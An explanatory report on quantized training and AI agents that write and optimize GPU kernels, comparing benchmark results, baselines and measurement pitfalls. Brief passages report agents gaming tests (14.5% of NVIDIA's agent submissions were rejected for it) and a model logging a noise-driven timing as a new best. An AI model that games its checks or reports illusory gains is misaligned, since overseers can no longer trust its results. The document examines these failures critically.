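Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, reached the same conclusion and suggested that the reason is that some rounding error never goes away. Suppose the best value for a parameter is 0.25, but the model can use only whole numbers. The program keeps an exact master copy of the parameter and raises it while the rounded value is 0. Once the copy passes 0.5, the rounded value jumps to 1, and the next update lowers the copy again. In their example, this cycle repeats forever. A larger model or more text reduces other sources of loss but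 not this one, so it matters more as training budgets grow.

If 4-bit training runs at three times the speed of BF16 and 8-bit training at 1.8 times, Kim and colleagues' formula implies that using 8 bits in both passes is better above roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra used far more, about 6.6 × 10²⁴, yet its measured gap was smaller than those of NVIDIA's smaller models. This result doesn't refute the formula, because NVIDIA showed that 4-bit training works at this scale, not that it reaches the same quality faster than 8-bit training. But the formula was fitted to models with at most 0.9 billion parameters, and it doesn't account for a switch to higher precision near the end of training.

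Engineers can also reduce the persistent error directly. Wang and colleagues looked for parameters whose rounded values kept jumping and reset those parameters' master copies to the nearest 4-bit value. This cut the extra training steps that MXFP4 needed from 20% to 5%, the smallest difference their test could detect.

Training arithmetic probably can't go much below four bits. Blackwell's Tensor Cores don't support any smaller floating-point format, and a 2-bit format would have only four possible values. Precision may be able to go lower for running models, because decode speed depends mostly on how many bytes the chip reads. Developers have already built models whose parameters take only two or three possible values.

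Older chips gain less from lower precision. The H100 has 8-bit floating-point arithmetic but not 4-bit, and the A100 has neither. Wang and colleagues used AMD's MI300X, which also lacks 4-bit arithmetic, so their program rounded numbers to 4 bits and converted them back to a higher precision before multiplying. That reproduces the rounding errors but saves no time. Older chips can still speed up decode by storing parameters in 4 bits and expanding them just before use.

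### How much is left to gain?

Leading developers have already taken part of this gain. DeepSeek trains in 8 bits and runs its latest models with 4-bit expert parameters. NVIDIA trains its largest model in 4 bits. Reflection trained Beam in BF16 and tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions for serving. The developers of the leading closed models publish few details, but they have had several years to adopt 8-bit training.

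Kim and colleagues use an 8-bit speedup of 1.8 for matrix multiplication, based on NVIDIA's figures. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of each training step, the whole run is about 1.45 times as fast as in BF16. Going from 8 bits to 4 would add a further factor of about 1.15 on a GB200 or 1.25 on a GB300. NVIDIA's MLPerf entries improved by 42% per chip in the round when it adopted NVFP4, a 4-bit format, but that figure includes other software improvements. A lab that already trains in 8 bits on Blackwell chips can expect a further speedup of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times, or less if the lower precision increases the loss. A lab that already trains in 8 bits on H100s has no faster training format to switch to.

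## How do AI systems write kernels, and do they beat experts?

AI agents can now write kernels that beat the best human-written ones. These kernels are usually a few percent faster on operations that experts have tuned for years, but can be several times as fast as the existing code on newer or less common operations.

Writing kernels suits AI systems because a program can grade the results without human judgment. The existing code defines the right answer, so a test program can run the old and new kernels on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both. Testers allow small differences between the outputs because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Timing also takes some care. The NVIDIA benchmark described in *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the chip's clock speed, clears its cache before every run and averages 150 timed runs.

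### The loop

Most systems have the model propose a kernel, compile it, test it, profile it and revise it. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a description of the operation, a slow PyTorch version and an empty function to fill in. The agent writes a kernel and submits it to a test program, which reports whether the outputs were right and how long the kernel took. If the kernel was slow, the agent can run a profiler, which records what each part of the chip was doing, and use the results to decide what to change. Each agent has up to 350 turns, and its fastest correct kernel is its final answer.

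Feedback makes a large difference. For *CUDA Agent* (2026), Dai, Wu and colleagues trained one model to write a kernel in a single attempt and another to work through the loop. The single-attempt model solved 77% of tasks, and its kernels averaged 0.69 times the speed of code from torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. The model trained with the loop solved 99%, and its kernels averaged 2.11 times torch.compile's speed. These average speeds, like most in this field, are geometric means, so doubling the speed of one kernel and halving that of another cancel out.

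### Three ways to run it

**Evolutionary search.** AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a database of programs and their scores. Fixed rules pick a parent program and a few others as inspiration, favoring both high scores and variety (*AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes a new version, a test program scores it, and the result goes into the database. The database is divided into "islands", which helps prevent one early success from crowding out other approaches. The language model only writes candidates, while the surrounding software decides what to build on and when to test. AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster, according to *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and Google has also used it to speed up Gemini training.

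**Reinforcement learning.** Researchers can also train a model to write better kernels. Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generated 6,000 practice problems, mostly by having a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations. A wrong kernel scored −1 and a correct one scored 1. The score rose to 2 if the kernel was more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beat torch.compile by that margin. Using the speedup itself as the reward worked less well, because some operations are much easier to speed up than others. The resulting kernels were only 1.25 times as fast as torch.compile's.

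Their first training run collapsed after 17 steps. CUDA, the language of many NVIDIA kernels, makes up less than 0.01% of pretraining data, so the model assigned very low probabilities to much of its own kernel code. Small rounding errors in those probabilities then caused large errors in the training updates. The researchers fixed this by first training the model on single attempts, then on examples of successful work in the loop.

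**General coding agents.** The third approach gives an ordinary coding agent the documentation, tools and test program, and lets it work for hours or days. The agent itself decides what to read, what to change and when to test. Chen and colleagues compared their agent with three evolutionary systems on an H100, with about 11 hours per task. The agent's kernels were on average 31% faster than those of the best evolutionary system.

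### From KernelBench to near-complete success

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) introduced the standard test of how well AI systems write kernels. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of kernels that are both correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. At the time, the benchmark was difficult even for models that could test and revise their work.

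Dai and colleagues ran several later models through the same loop:

| Model | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Average speed relative to torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 67% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Seed1.6, CUDA Agent's starting point | 74% | 27% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 91% | 70% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 95% | 66% | 1.46 |
| CUDA Agent (March 2026) | 99% | 97% | 2.11 |

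On the complete models, the hardest level, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the compiler half the time and CUDA Agent 90% of the time.

AI systems can now write correct kernels easily, but they still usually need several rounds of work to write fast ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five independent attempts at each task, with no feedback. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 96–99% of the tasks at each level, but its kernels ran at 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch when PyTorch could use the Tensor Cores. Under KernelBench's original test, which had a baseline without Tensor Cores and weaker checks for wrong outputs, the figure would have been 1.43. *KernelBench-Verified* didn't test CUDA Agent, so it is unclear how much of that system's lead would remain against the faster baseline.

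PyTorch is also a weak baseline. *SOLAR* (2026) found that ordinary PyTorch takes 4.3 times the minimum running time the hardware allows on KernelBench's single operations, and 55 times the minimum on its complete models. A kernel can therefore beat PyTorch easily and still waste most of the chip's capacity. Very large speedups, such as the 52-fold one Anthropic has reported, are hard to interpret without details of the starting code.

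### Seven days on attention

Attention on a B200 is much harder to speed up. Human experts had spent months on both FlashAttention-4 and the attention kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. In the AVO study, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA asked a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write an attention kernel for the chip. The agent had programming guides, details of the chip and the source code of existing kernels, including FlashAttention-4. It could save a new version only if the outputs were correct and the kernel was at least as fast as the best so far.

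The agent worked for seven days without human help, trying more than 500 directions and saving 40 versions. The fastest version reached 1,668 TFLOP/s, or 74% of the B200's dense 16-bit peak. FlashAttention-4 reached 71% in its developers' own tests.

The gains were largest for causal attention, in which each token ignores later ones, as in most language models. The new kernel was 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 on this task. Its lead over FlashAttention-4 was 3.7–8.8% when compared with the speeds that FlashAttention-4's developers had published. For non-causal attention, the kernel beat cuDNN by 1.8–2.4% on long texts, but the differences on short texts were too small to distinguish from noise.

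Progress came in jumps. The largest jump the researchers measured came from changing the correction described earlier, in which a kernel rescales its running values when it finds a new largest score. In version 19, groups of threads checked whether they needed the correction and skipped it if they didn't. This saved arithmetic, but the threads had to wait for one another at every check. Version 20 always computed the correction factor, using 1 when the largest score hadn't changed. All the threads then followed the same path, which also allowed a faster way to keep memory operations in order. Version 20 did more arithmetic, but it made non-causal attention 8.1% faster. Causal attention gained only 1.6%, because tiles that contain later tokens still needed the old method.

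The agent also moved registers, the chip's fastest storage, between groups of threads. It had been using FlashAttention-4's allocation, but profiling showed that the threads doing corrections were running out of registers while those computing softmax had plenty to spare. Moving a few registers made non-causal attention 2.1% faster.

The kernel also performed well outside the cases the agent had optimized. Across 80 combinations of text length, batch size and attention type, it averaged 3% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 10% faster than cuDNN. It was faster than FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them and faster than cuDNN in 68. The agent needed only 30 more minutes to adapt it to grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one set of keys and values. That version was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

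The system also had a supervisor, which reviewed the history and suggested new directions when the agent stalled or repeated failed edits. NVIDIA emphasizes that the main agent still decided what to change and test. In separate 24-hour tests on two other operations, kernels written without the supervisor took 88% and 48% longer to run. Kernels written without the documentation and example code took only 2% and 14% longer.

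The study has two important limits. The agent started with access to the experts' best design, so it improved on their work without having to rediscover it. The attention results cover only the forward pass, but training also needs a backward pass.

### Scoring against the hardware limit

Because speedups depend so much on the baseline, Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA built SOL-ExecBench around the chip's limits. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest a chip could possibly run something. The benchmark has 235 problems from 124 AI models, covering 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic on a B200. For each one, a program applies the roofline model to calculate a minimum time:

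T_SOL = max(total FLOP / peak FLOP/s, total bytes / memory bandwidth)

If T_b is the baseline's time and T_k is the new kernel's time, the score is:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 closes half the gap and scores 50 / (25 + 50), or 0.67.

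NVIDIA first ran its own agents on the problems, with ordinary PyTorch code as the baseline. Their median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit. NVIDIA's checks rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for gaming the test. A solution's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close it came to the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than ten times the minimum time.

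These agents' solutions then became the baseline for a harder test. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had a team of agents work on all 235 problems. One agent planned and assigned the work, and the others wrote and tested kernels on 27 B200s. After three weeks, the kernels were on average 38% faster than the baseline. They were faster on 149 problems (63%) and more than twice as fast on 45 (19%).

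One of the agents' better ideas was to avoid scaling and rounding when converting numbers to FP4, a 4-bit format. Since FP4 has only 16 codes, an agent worked out in advance which range of inputs leads to each code, so the kernel could look up the code directly. Together with other changes, this made part of a mixture-of-experts layer 39% faster.

The median score was only 0.56, equivalent to closing about a fifth of the remaining gap. This score can't be compared with the earlier 0.732, because the baseline was much faster. Cursor thinks more chips would have helped, since hundreds of agents had to share 27.

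### A contest without human-written code

The MLSys 2026 conference held a contest for AI-written kernels on Blackwell chips, which drew 245 submissions. The baseline was FlashInfer, a widely used library of kernels for running language models. Teams could let agents work alone or have people guide them.

*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports first and third places for agents working alone, and second place in a category with human guidance. No human wrote or edited any kernel code in these entries. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, first wrote a correct version in Triton, then translated it to CUDA and used a profiler to improve it. In the guided entry, people gave short suggestions, such as using the Tensor Cores for a certain step, without opening the code.

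In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers that was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's in the official test. In its own tests, the team measured far larger gains on DeepSeek's sparse attention, which scores the earlier tokens and then applies attention to the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. The AI-written kernel for choosing tokens was 21 times as fast as FlashInfer's, and the AI-written attention kernel was 18 times as fast.

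Part of the first gain came from a shortcut. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the model selects them all, so the kernel doesn't need to compute any scores. This applied to 69 of the 128 test cases. The shortcut is legitimate and useful for short texts, but it would save nothing on longer ones.

### Where the large gains are

The size of the gain depends strongly on how much work experts had already done:

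| Operation | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit (Cursor) | NVIDIA's cuBLAS library | 14% slower overall, up to 9% faster for small batches |
| Causal attention (AVO) | NVIDIA's cuDNN library | 0.4–3.5% faster |
| Triangle attention, for protein models (AVO) | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance library | about 5% less time |
| Grouped matrix multiplication, 4-bit (AVO) | OpenAI's Triton kernel | 1.10 times as fast |
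| Sparse attention (AVO) | MiniMax's own kernel | 1.49 times |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 8-bit (AVO) | FlashInfer-Bench | 1.60 times |
| Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to attention (AVO) | Flash Linear Attention library | up to 4.1 times |
| DeepSeek sparse attention (contest team) | FlashInfer | 18 times |

Companies have paid experts to tune matrix multiplication and standard attention for every new chip, so little room for improvement remains in those kernels. Far fewer people have worked on Gated DeltaNet, and the agent cut the running time of one test case from 1.785 to 0.435 milliseconds.

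The same pattern appears within a single operation. Oliaro and colleagues, at Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University, used an agent to write attention kernels for Blackwell. The kernels were 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 across a wide range of settings, but only 1.10 times as fast on input sizes from real models. The pattern also holds for whole serving programs. In Kamahori and colleagues' VibeServe system, agents write all the software for serving a model. That software only matched the leading programs on a common setup, but was 1.7 to 6.3 times as fast on unusual ones.

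Agents may therefore matter most when a model design or a chip is new. Human experts took about two years to write an attention kernel that made good use of the H100. An agent that could do similar work in a week would shorten the period in which new chips run slow code, even if its kernel were barely better than the experts' final version. It would also make unusual model designs easier to try, since they would no longer need years of tuning to run as efficiently as the standard one.

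### How much do agents still need experts?

Some agents do much worse when they work alone. Before building their successful system, Oliaro and colleagues tried a fully automatic one, in which a program chose from 16 standard optimizations and Claude Opus 4.8 carried them out. The system had a profiler, documentation and notes from earlier attempts. After 62 hours, its attention kernel for an H200 had reached only half of FlashAttention-3's speed.

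They then gave a general coding agent more freedom and had a person ask it short questions, such as "Is the baseline winning on kernel cycles or only on wallclock?" On the same task, this agent's kernel ran 1.13 times as fast as FlashAttention-3. Over the whole project, people sent 162 messages while the agents made about 11,500 tool calls. The largest gains followed questions that challenged a supposed limit or pointed to a different part of the system. The researchers have since compiled 101 general questions for agents to ask themselves, but 72 come only from published sources and remain untested.

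Luo and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the contest. Their agents kept making small changes after progress had stopped, abandoned good ideas because of unrelated bugs, and missed useful published examples. Someone with limited knowledge of kernels could often correct these mistakes. AVO's supervisor corrects them automatically, which may be one reason its agent could work alone for a week.

Li and colleagues' D2K-Bench measures the gap more directly. It has 26 tasks from widely used software, all of which the researchers chose because experts had found a better algorithm or a way to move less data. Agents worked on each task twice, once alone and once with a written explanation of the experts' design but not their code. Speeds are relative to the first correct kernel from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and a failed task counts as 0.5:

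| | Alone | With the experts' design |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Four of the five models, working alone, reached only 50–59% of the experts' speed. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts once it had their design, which means much of its shortfall came from not finding the right approach.

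One such design is the experts' program for Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that repeatedly transforms a large rectangular matrix. The obvious program performs five steps, each with two multiplications involving that matrix. The experts' version combines several steps using smaller square matrices and applies the result to the large matrix only twice, which reduces the multiplications involving it from ten to four. Some agents' Muon kernels ran faster than the "hardware limit" because that limit was calculated from the amount of arithmetic in the obvious program, and these kernels did less.

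GPT-6 Astra's kernels, however, were 15% faster than the experts' without guidance, even though the agents had to write in Triton rather than a lower-level language. The experts' designs still made its kernels another 24% faster, mostly through ideas for better algorithms.

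## What do the reported speedups measure?

AI-written kernels have beaten existing code by anything from less than 1% to a factor of more than 50. Much of that range comes from differences in the existing code, because a speedup is a ratio:

speedup = time the baseline takes / time the new kernel takes

A kernel that takes 10 microseconds is 50 times as fast as a baseline that takes 500, but only 3% faster than one that takes 10.3. The kernel takes the same skill to write in both cases, so a reported speedup alone doesn't measure that skill.

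### The same kernels against two baselines

*AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written kernels with both ordinary PyTorch and expert code. Its system used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make 50 attempts at each of three operations on a B200. The operations came from software that runs language models for customers. The table gives relative speeds, and the middle column is the first divided by the third.

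| Operation | AI kernel against PyTorch | Expert kernel against PyTorch | AI kernel against expert kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention during decode | 18.17 | about 120 | 0.15 |
| Normalization | 7.22 | 4.1 | 1.75 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

The AI-written attention kernel was 6.5 times slower than the experts' kernel, the worst result of the three, although it looks like the most successful when compared with PyTorch. The AI kernel went through all the earlier tokens twice to compute softmax, whereas the expert kernel goes through them once, uses 8-bit numbers for the attention weights and relies on instructions specific to Blackwell chips.

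For matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, so "ordinary PyTorch" was already expert code. Normalization involves little arithmetic, and the AI kernel beat the expert-written code by loading each row of 2,048 numbers in one piece and doing all the work in the chip's fastest storage.

Using compiled code as the baseline also changes the measured speedup. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports timings for table lookups, a common step in recommender systems. Ordinary PyTorch took 0.182 milliseconds and torch.compile took 0.044. An AI kernel that only matched the compiler would therefore be about four times as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

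### Anthropic's training-code test and kernel task

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model the same test before release. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

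Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 give more results, including those for a separate kernel-writing task. The kernel figures are each model's best result on the hard version of the task, while the training-code figures are averages.

| Model | Training code | Kernel task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 3 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17 | 252 |
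| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 190 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52 | 399 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51 | 372 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 70 | 431 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 69 | 449 |

Anthropic estimates that a person would need one hour to make the kernel in this task 4 times as fast, eight hours to make it 200 times as fast and 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. The last 32 hours therefore make the kernel only 1.5 times as fast as it was after eight. Most of the speedup probably comes from removing waste in the starting code, which an expert can do in a day. Opus 5's kernel is 449 times as fast as the starting code but only 1.5 times as fast as the 40-hour result, which is still impressive.

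The surrounding software matters too. Opus 4.6 reached 190 times with Anthropic's standard setup and 427 times with an experimental one.

Because Anthropic uses the same task and checks each time, the rise from 3 to about 70 is good evidence that its models are becoming much better at this kind of work. It doesn't show that they could make Anthropic's own training runs 50 times as fast. If the new code does the same amount of arithmetic as the old, a 52-fold speedup is possible only if the old code used less than 2% of the hardware's peak. Under the same condition, a production run at 40% MFU could become at most 2.5 times as fast.

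The measured speedup depends heavily on the starting code. In a harder version of the test, which starts with already optimized code and uses a more neutral prompt, Opus 5's average speedup fell from 69 times to 14, and Mythos 5's from 70 to 8. Even 14 times is far more than a well-tuned production run could gain, so the "optimized" code probably still left most of the hardware's capacity unused.

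Anthropic has also found that large speedups on such tasks don't translate directly into faster research. In July 2026 it judged that AI assistance had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its overall pace of AI progress. It no longer relies on these tests to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, because recent models exceed its human benchmarks on nearly all of them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited this saturation as one reason it was less confident that the risk from automated research is low.

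### METR's revision of KernelBench

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found problems with both the tasks in KernelBench and how researchers had tested models on them. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used. In some, every output lay within 0.01 of zero, so rounding errors could be as large as the result. In others, the output barely depended on the input. For instance, one kind of task asked for the average of a softmax, which is always the same because softmax weights sum to 1. METR also removed tasks whose outputs were nearly uniform, since these are unrealistically easy to speed up.

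It then added 14 harder tasks from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and a video generator. KernelBench's developers later revised the benchmark too. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, they replaced a task only if they couldn't fix it.

METR also developed an agent that made up to 300 attempts at each task, eight at a time, building on the faster results. The best kernel for each task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 gave an average speedup of 1.81 times, compared with 1.05 times for the best kernels from the original KernelBench tests on the same tasks. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81 times by itself, and the best kernels from all the models averaged 2.01 times.

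METR attributes most of the improvement to the agent software and better prompts. It spent up to $35 per task on each agent, compared with about $1 in the original tests, and kernel speeds were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. So a low score can result from a small budget as well as a weak model.

METR's scoring rule also raised its average. If every attempt was slower than the original code, METR used the original and counted the speedup as 1. Other studies count slowdowns as less than 1, which lowers their averages. This difference helps explain why models from early 2025 averaged a speedup of 1.81 times in METR's test while GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, averaged 0.88 in *KernelBench-Verified*. *KernelBench-Verified* also allowed far fewer attempts and used a faster baseline.

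A modest speedup over naive code can be worth paying for. METR calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100. At 1.81 times the speed, 27 hours of work takes 15, which saves 12 hours of chip time. Such speedups help small research groups most, because they often run ordinary PyTorch. METR estimated that leading companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing how they serve each model design, so they start from much faster code.

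### Kernels from production software

The most useful baseline for a company is the code it already runs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, used this baseline at Alibaba. They recorded what the company's chips were doing while serving about 20 models, and chose 30 operations with 440 combinations of input sizes. Five of the operations accounted for 64% of the chip time, and one attention operation alone accounted for 36%.

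Six AI agents then wrote kernels for these operations. The table compares their kernels with torch.compile, with Alibaba's production kernels and with the hardware limit from the roofline model:

| Model | Correct | Against torch.compile | Against production | Share of hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 3.06 | 0.85 | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 2.29 | 0.99 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 85% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 4.7% |
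| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 46% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 0.63 | 0.12 | 1.2% |

GPT-5.5's typical kernel was three times as fast as the compiler's but 15% slower than Alibaba's production kernel. Both comparisons are medians that cover only correct kernels and treat every operation equally. The last column gives more weight to operations that use more chip time and counts an operation as zero if the agent never solved it. GPT-5.5 therefore leads in that column, even though Opus 4.7 came closer to the production kernels. GPT-5.5 did much better on compute-bound operations, which include the most heavily used ones.

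The test was harder than most because the agents had to write for an unnamed non-NVIDIA chip in FlyDSL, a language that barely appears in their training data. They would probably have done better with CUDA or Triton on an NVIDIA chip.

The models also did better with more help. Yang and colleagues built a system that gave the agent profiling tools, 298 files of example kernels and 244 documents about optimization. When the agent had nothing new to try, a new one took over with only part of its notes. They tested the system on three operations with each of two models, Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, and all six kernels beat the production versions by 6% to 31%. But each comparison used a single input size and one timed run.

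For one of those operations, a step in an alternative to attention, the speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Qwen's kernel took 79 microseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for torch.compile's code and 95 microseconds for Alibaba's production kernel. It was therefore 38 times as fast as the compiler's code and 1.2 times as fast as Alibaba's kernel.

Production code can be a weak baseline too. In the attention test, the input had an unusual size that didn't divide evenly into tiles. The production kernel, which has to handle many sizes, reached only 36% of the hardware limit. Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel for that one size that reached 42%, making it 1.17 times as fast. The gain is useful if that size comes up often, but it may not carry over to other sizes.

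### Correctness

A speedup is useless if the kernel gives wrong answers, and wrong answers are easy to miss. Of the 683 failures in Yang and colleagues' main test, 257 were kernels that ran normally and returned output of the right size and type but with the wrong numbers.

Some errors appear only at certain input sizes. A kernel that processes columns in tiles of 128 and doesn't check for an incomplete tile works on a matrix with 1,024 columns, which is exactly eight tiles, but can fail on one with 1,000. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) criticizes popular benchmarks for testing each kernel at only one size. The study tested 24 kernels on randomly chosen sizes and compared the outputs with a 64-bit calculation. This method caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The researchers assembled the set themselves, so the result doesn't measure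 how often AI-written kernels have such bugs.

Testers also have to decide how much rounding error to allow. Yang and colleagues ran each kernel on five sets of random inputs and accepted an output if:

error ≤ 0.01 + 0.05 × size of the correct value

The check allows an error of up to 0.11 when the correct value is 2, but about ten times the correct value when that value is 0.001, so it is nearly meaningless for very small outputs. Agarwal and colleagues instead required the error over the whole output to be under 2% of the output's overall size.

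The right limit depends on how the kernel will be used. METR notes that developers who deploy a kernel also check how well the whole model performs and whether training stays stable.

Some early record speedups reflected faults in the scoring. The AI company Turing reports that the average speedup on one benchmark fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times after its developers removed flawed tasks.

### Timing noise

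The time a kernel takes varies slightly from run to run. This hardly affects a 50-fold speedup, but it can create or hide one of 1% or 2%. In an example from the Mythos Preview system card, the model had finished optimizing a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code. The median time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, an apparent gain of 1.4% with no change to the code.

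Careful testers, such as NVIDIA in SOL-ExecBench, therefore keep conditions as constant as they can. In their main tests, Du and colleagues also ran each kernel ten times to warm up, timed 100 more runs, and discarded the five fastest and five slowest. Without such precautions, gains as small as the 0.4–3.5% that NVIDIA's agent achieved over cuDNN on attention are hard to trust.

Agarwal and colleagues checked GPT-5.6's kernels for 56 single operations from KernelBench on an A100, comparing each with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. The model solved 91% of the tasks, but only 22 kernels were both correct and faster than the baseline. The median speedup among those 22 was 1.24 times, and the largest was 3.06 times. Three other apparent speedups disappeared when the researchers timed those kernels again.

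Measurement errors can also hide real gains. The researchers once withdrew a valid speedup because their timing program paused between runs, which let the chip's clock slow down. In another test, three correct kernels appeared to have errors of 140% because the program had given them and the reference code different random parameters. The researchers found ten measurement mistakes in all, four of them by running a hand-written kernel they knew was good through the whole process.

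## How much do AI-written kernels speed up whole systems?

A much faster kernel may barely speed up the system it belongs to. The clearest example from a leading lab is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolutionary search system. It made an important matrix multiplication kernel for the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### Amdahl's law

The overall gain depends on how much of the time the kernel took in the first place. Engineers calculate it with Amdahl's law:

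overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time spent on the improved part, and s is the factor by which that part sped up. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

Google doesn't give p, but its two figures imply a value. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the new kernel takes 81% as long as the old one, a saving of 19%. To cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore have saved only about 5%. The table shows the overall speedup for kernels that take larger shares:

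| Kernel's share of running time | Kernel 1.23 times as fast | 2 times | 10 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.15 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

The overall gain was only 1% because the kernel was a small part of the job. AlphaEvolve improved the kernel by finding better rules for cutting the matrices into tiles. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports an average gain of 23% over rules that human experts had designed.

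AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but Google doesn't report how this affected the speed of a whole model. In Lambda's optimized training test, attention took 18% of each step. If all of that ran 1.325 times as fast, the step would take about 4% less time.

### Google's other savings

AlphaEvolve's largest reported saving in computing came from writing a simple scheduling rule, not a kernel. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers, uses the rule to recover an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule reduces "stranded resources". A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle, so it helps to put jobs that need a lot of memory on the same machine as jobs that need little.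 Google hasn't said how much of the recovered capacity is on AI accelerators.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google now regularly uses the system to design TPUs, and that its next generation of TPUs includes a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding which data to drop from a full cache, which had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and helped reduce the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

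These results show that AlphaEvolve is useful for many kinds of engineering, but not how much faster Google now trains or runs its models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or for total computing saved. Google Cloud's introduction to AlphaEvolve repeats the original figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1%.

### Larger gains on less-tuned systems

Some of Google's customers have gained far more. Klarna, a financial services company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the model's quality also improved. Doubling a system's speed requires changing parts that take up at least half of its running time, so a single minor kernel couldn't have produced this gain. Klarna's engineers, quoted by Google Cloud, say AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites". Such rewrites can reduce the arithmetic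 a model needs, so some of the gain may have come from doing less arithmetic rather than from using the chips better.

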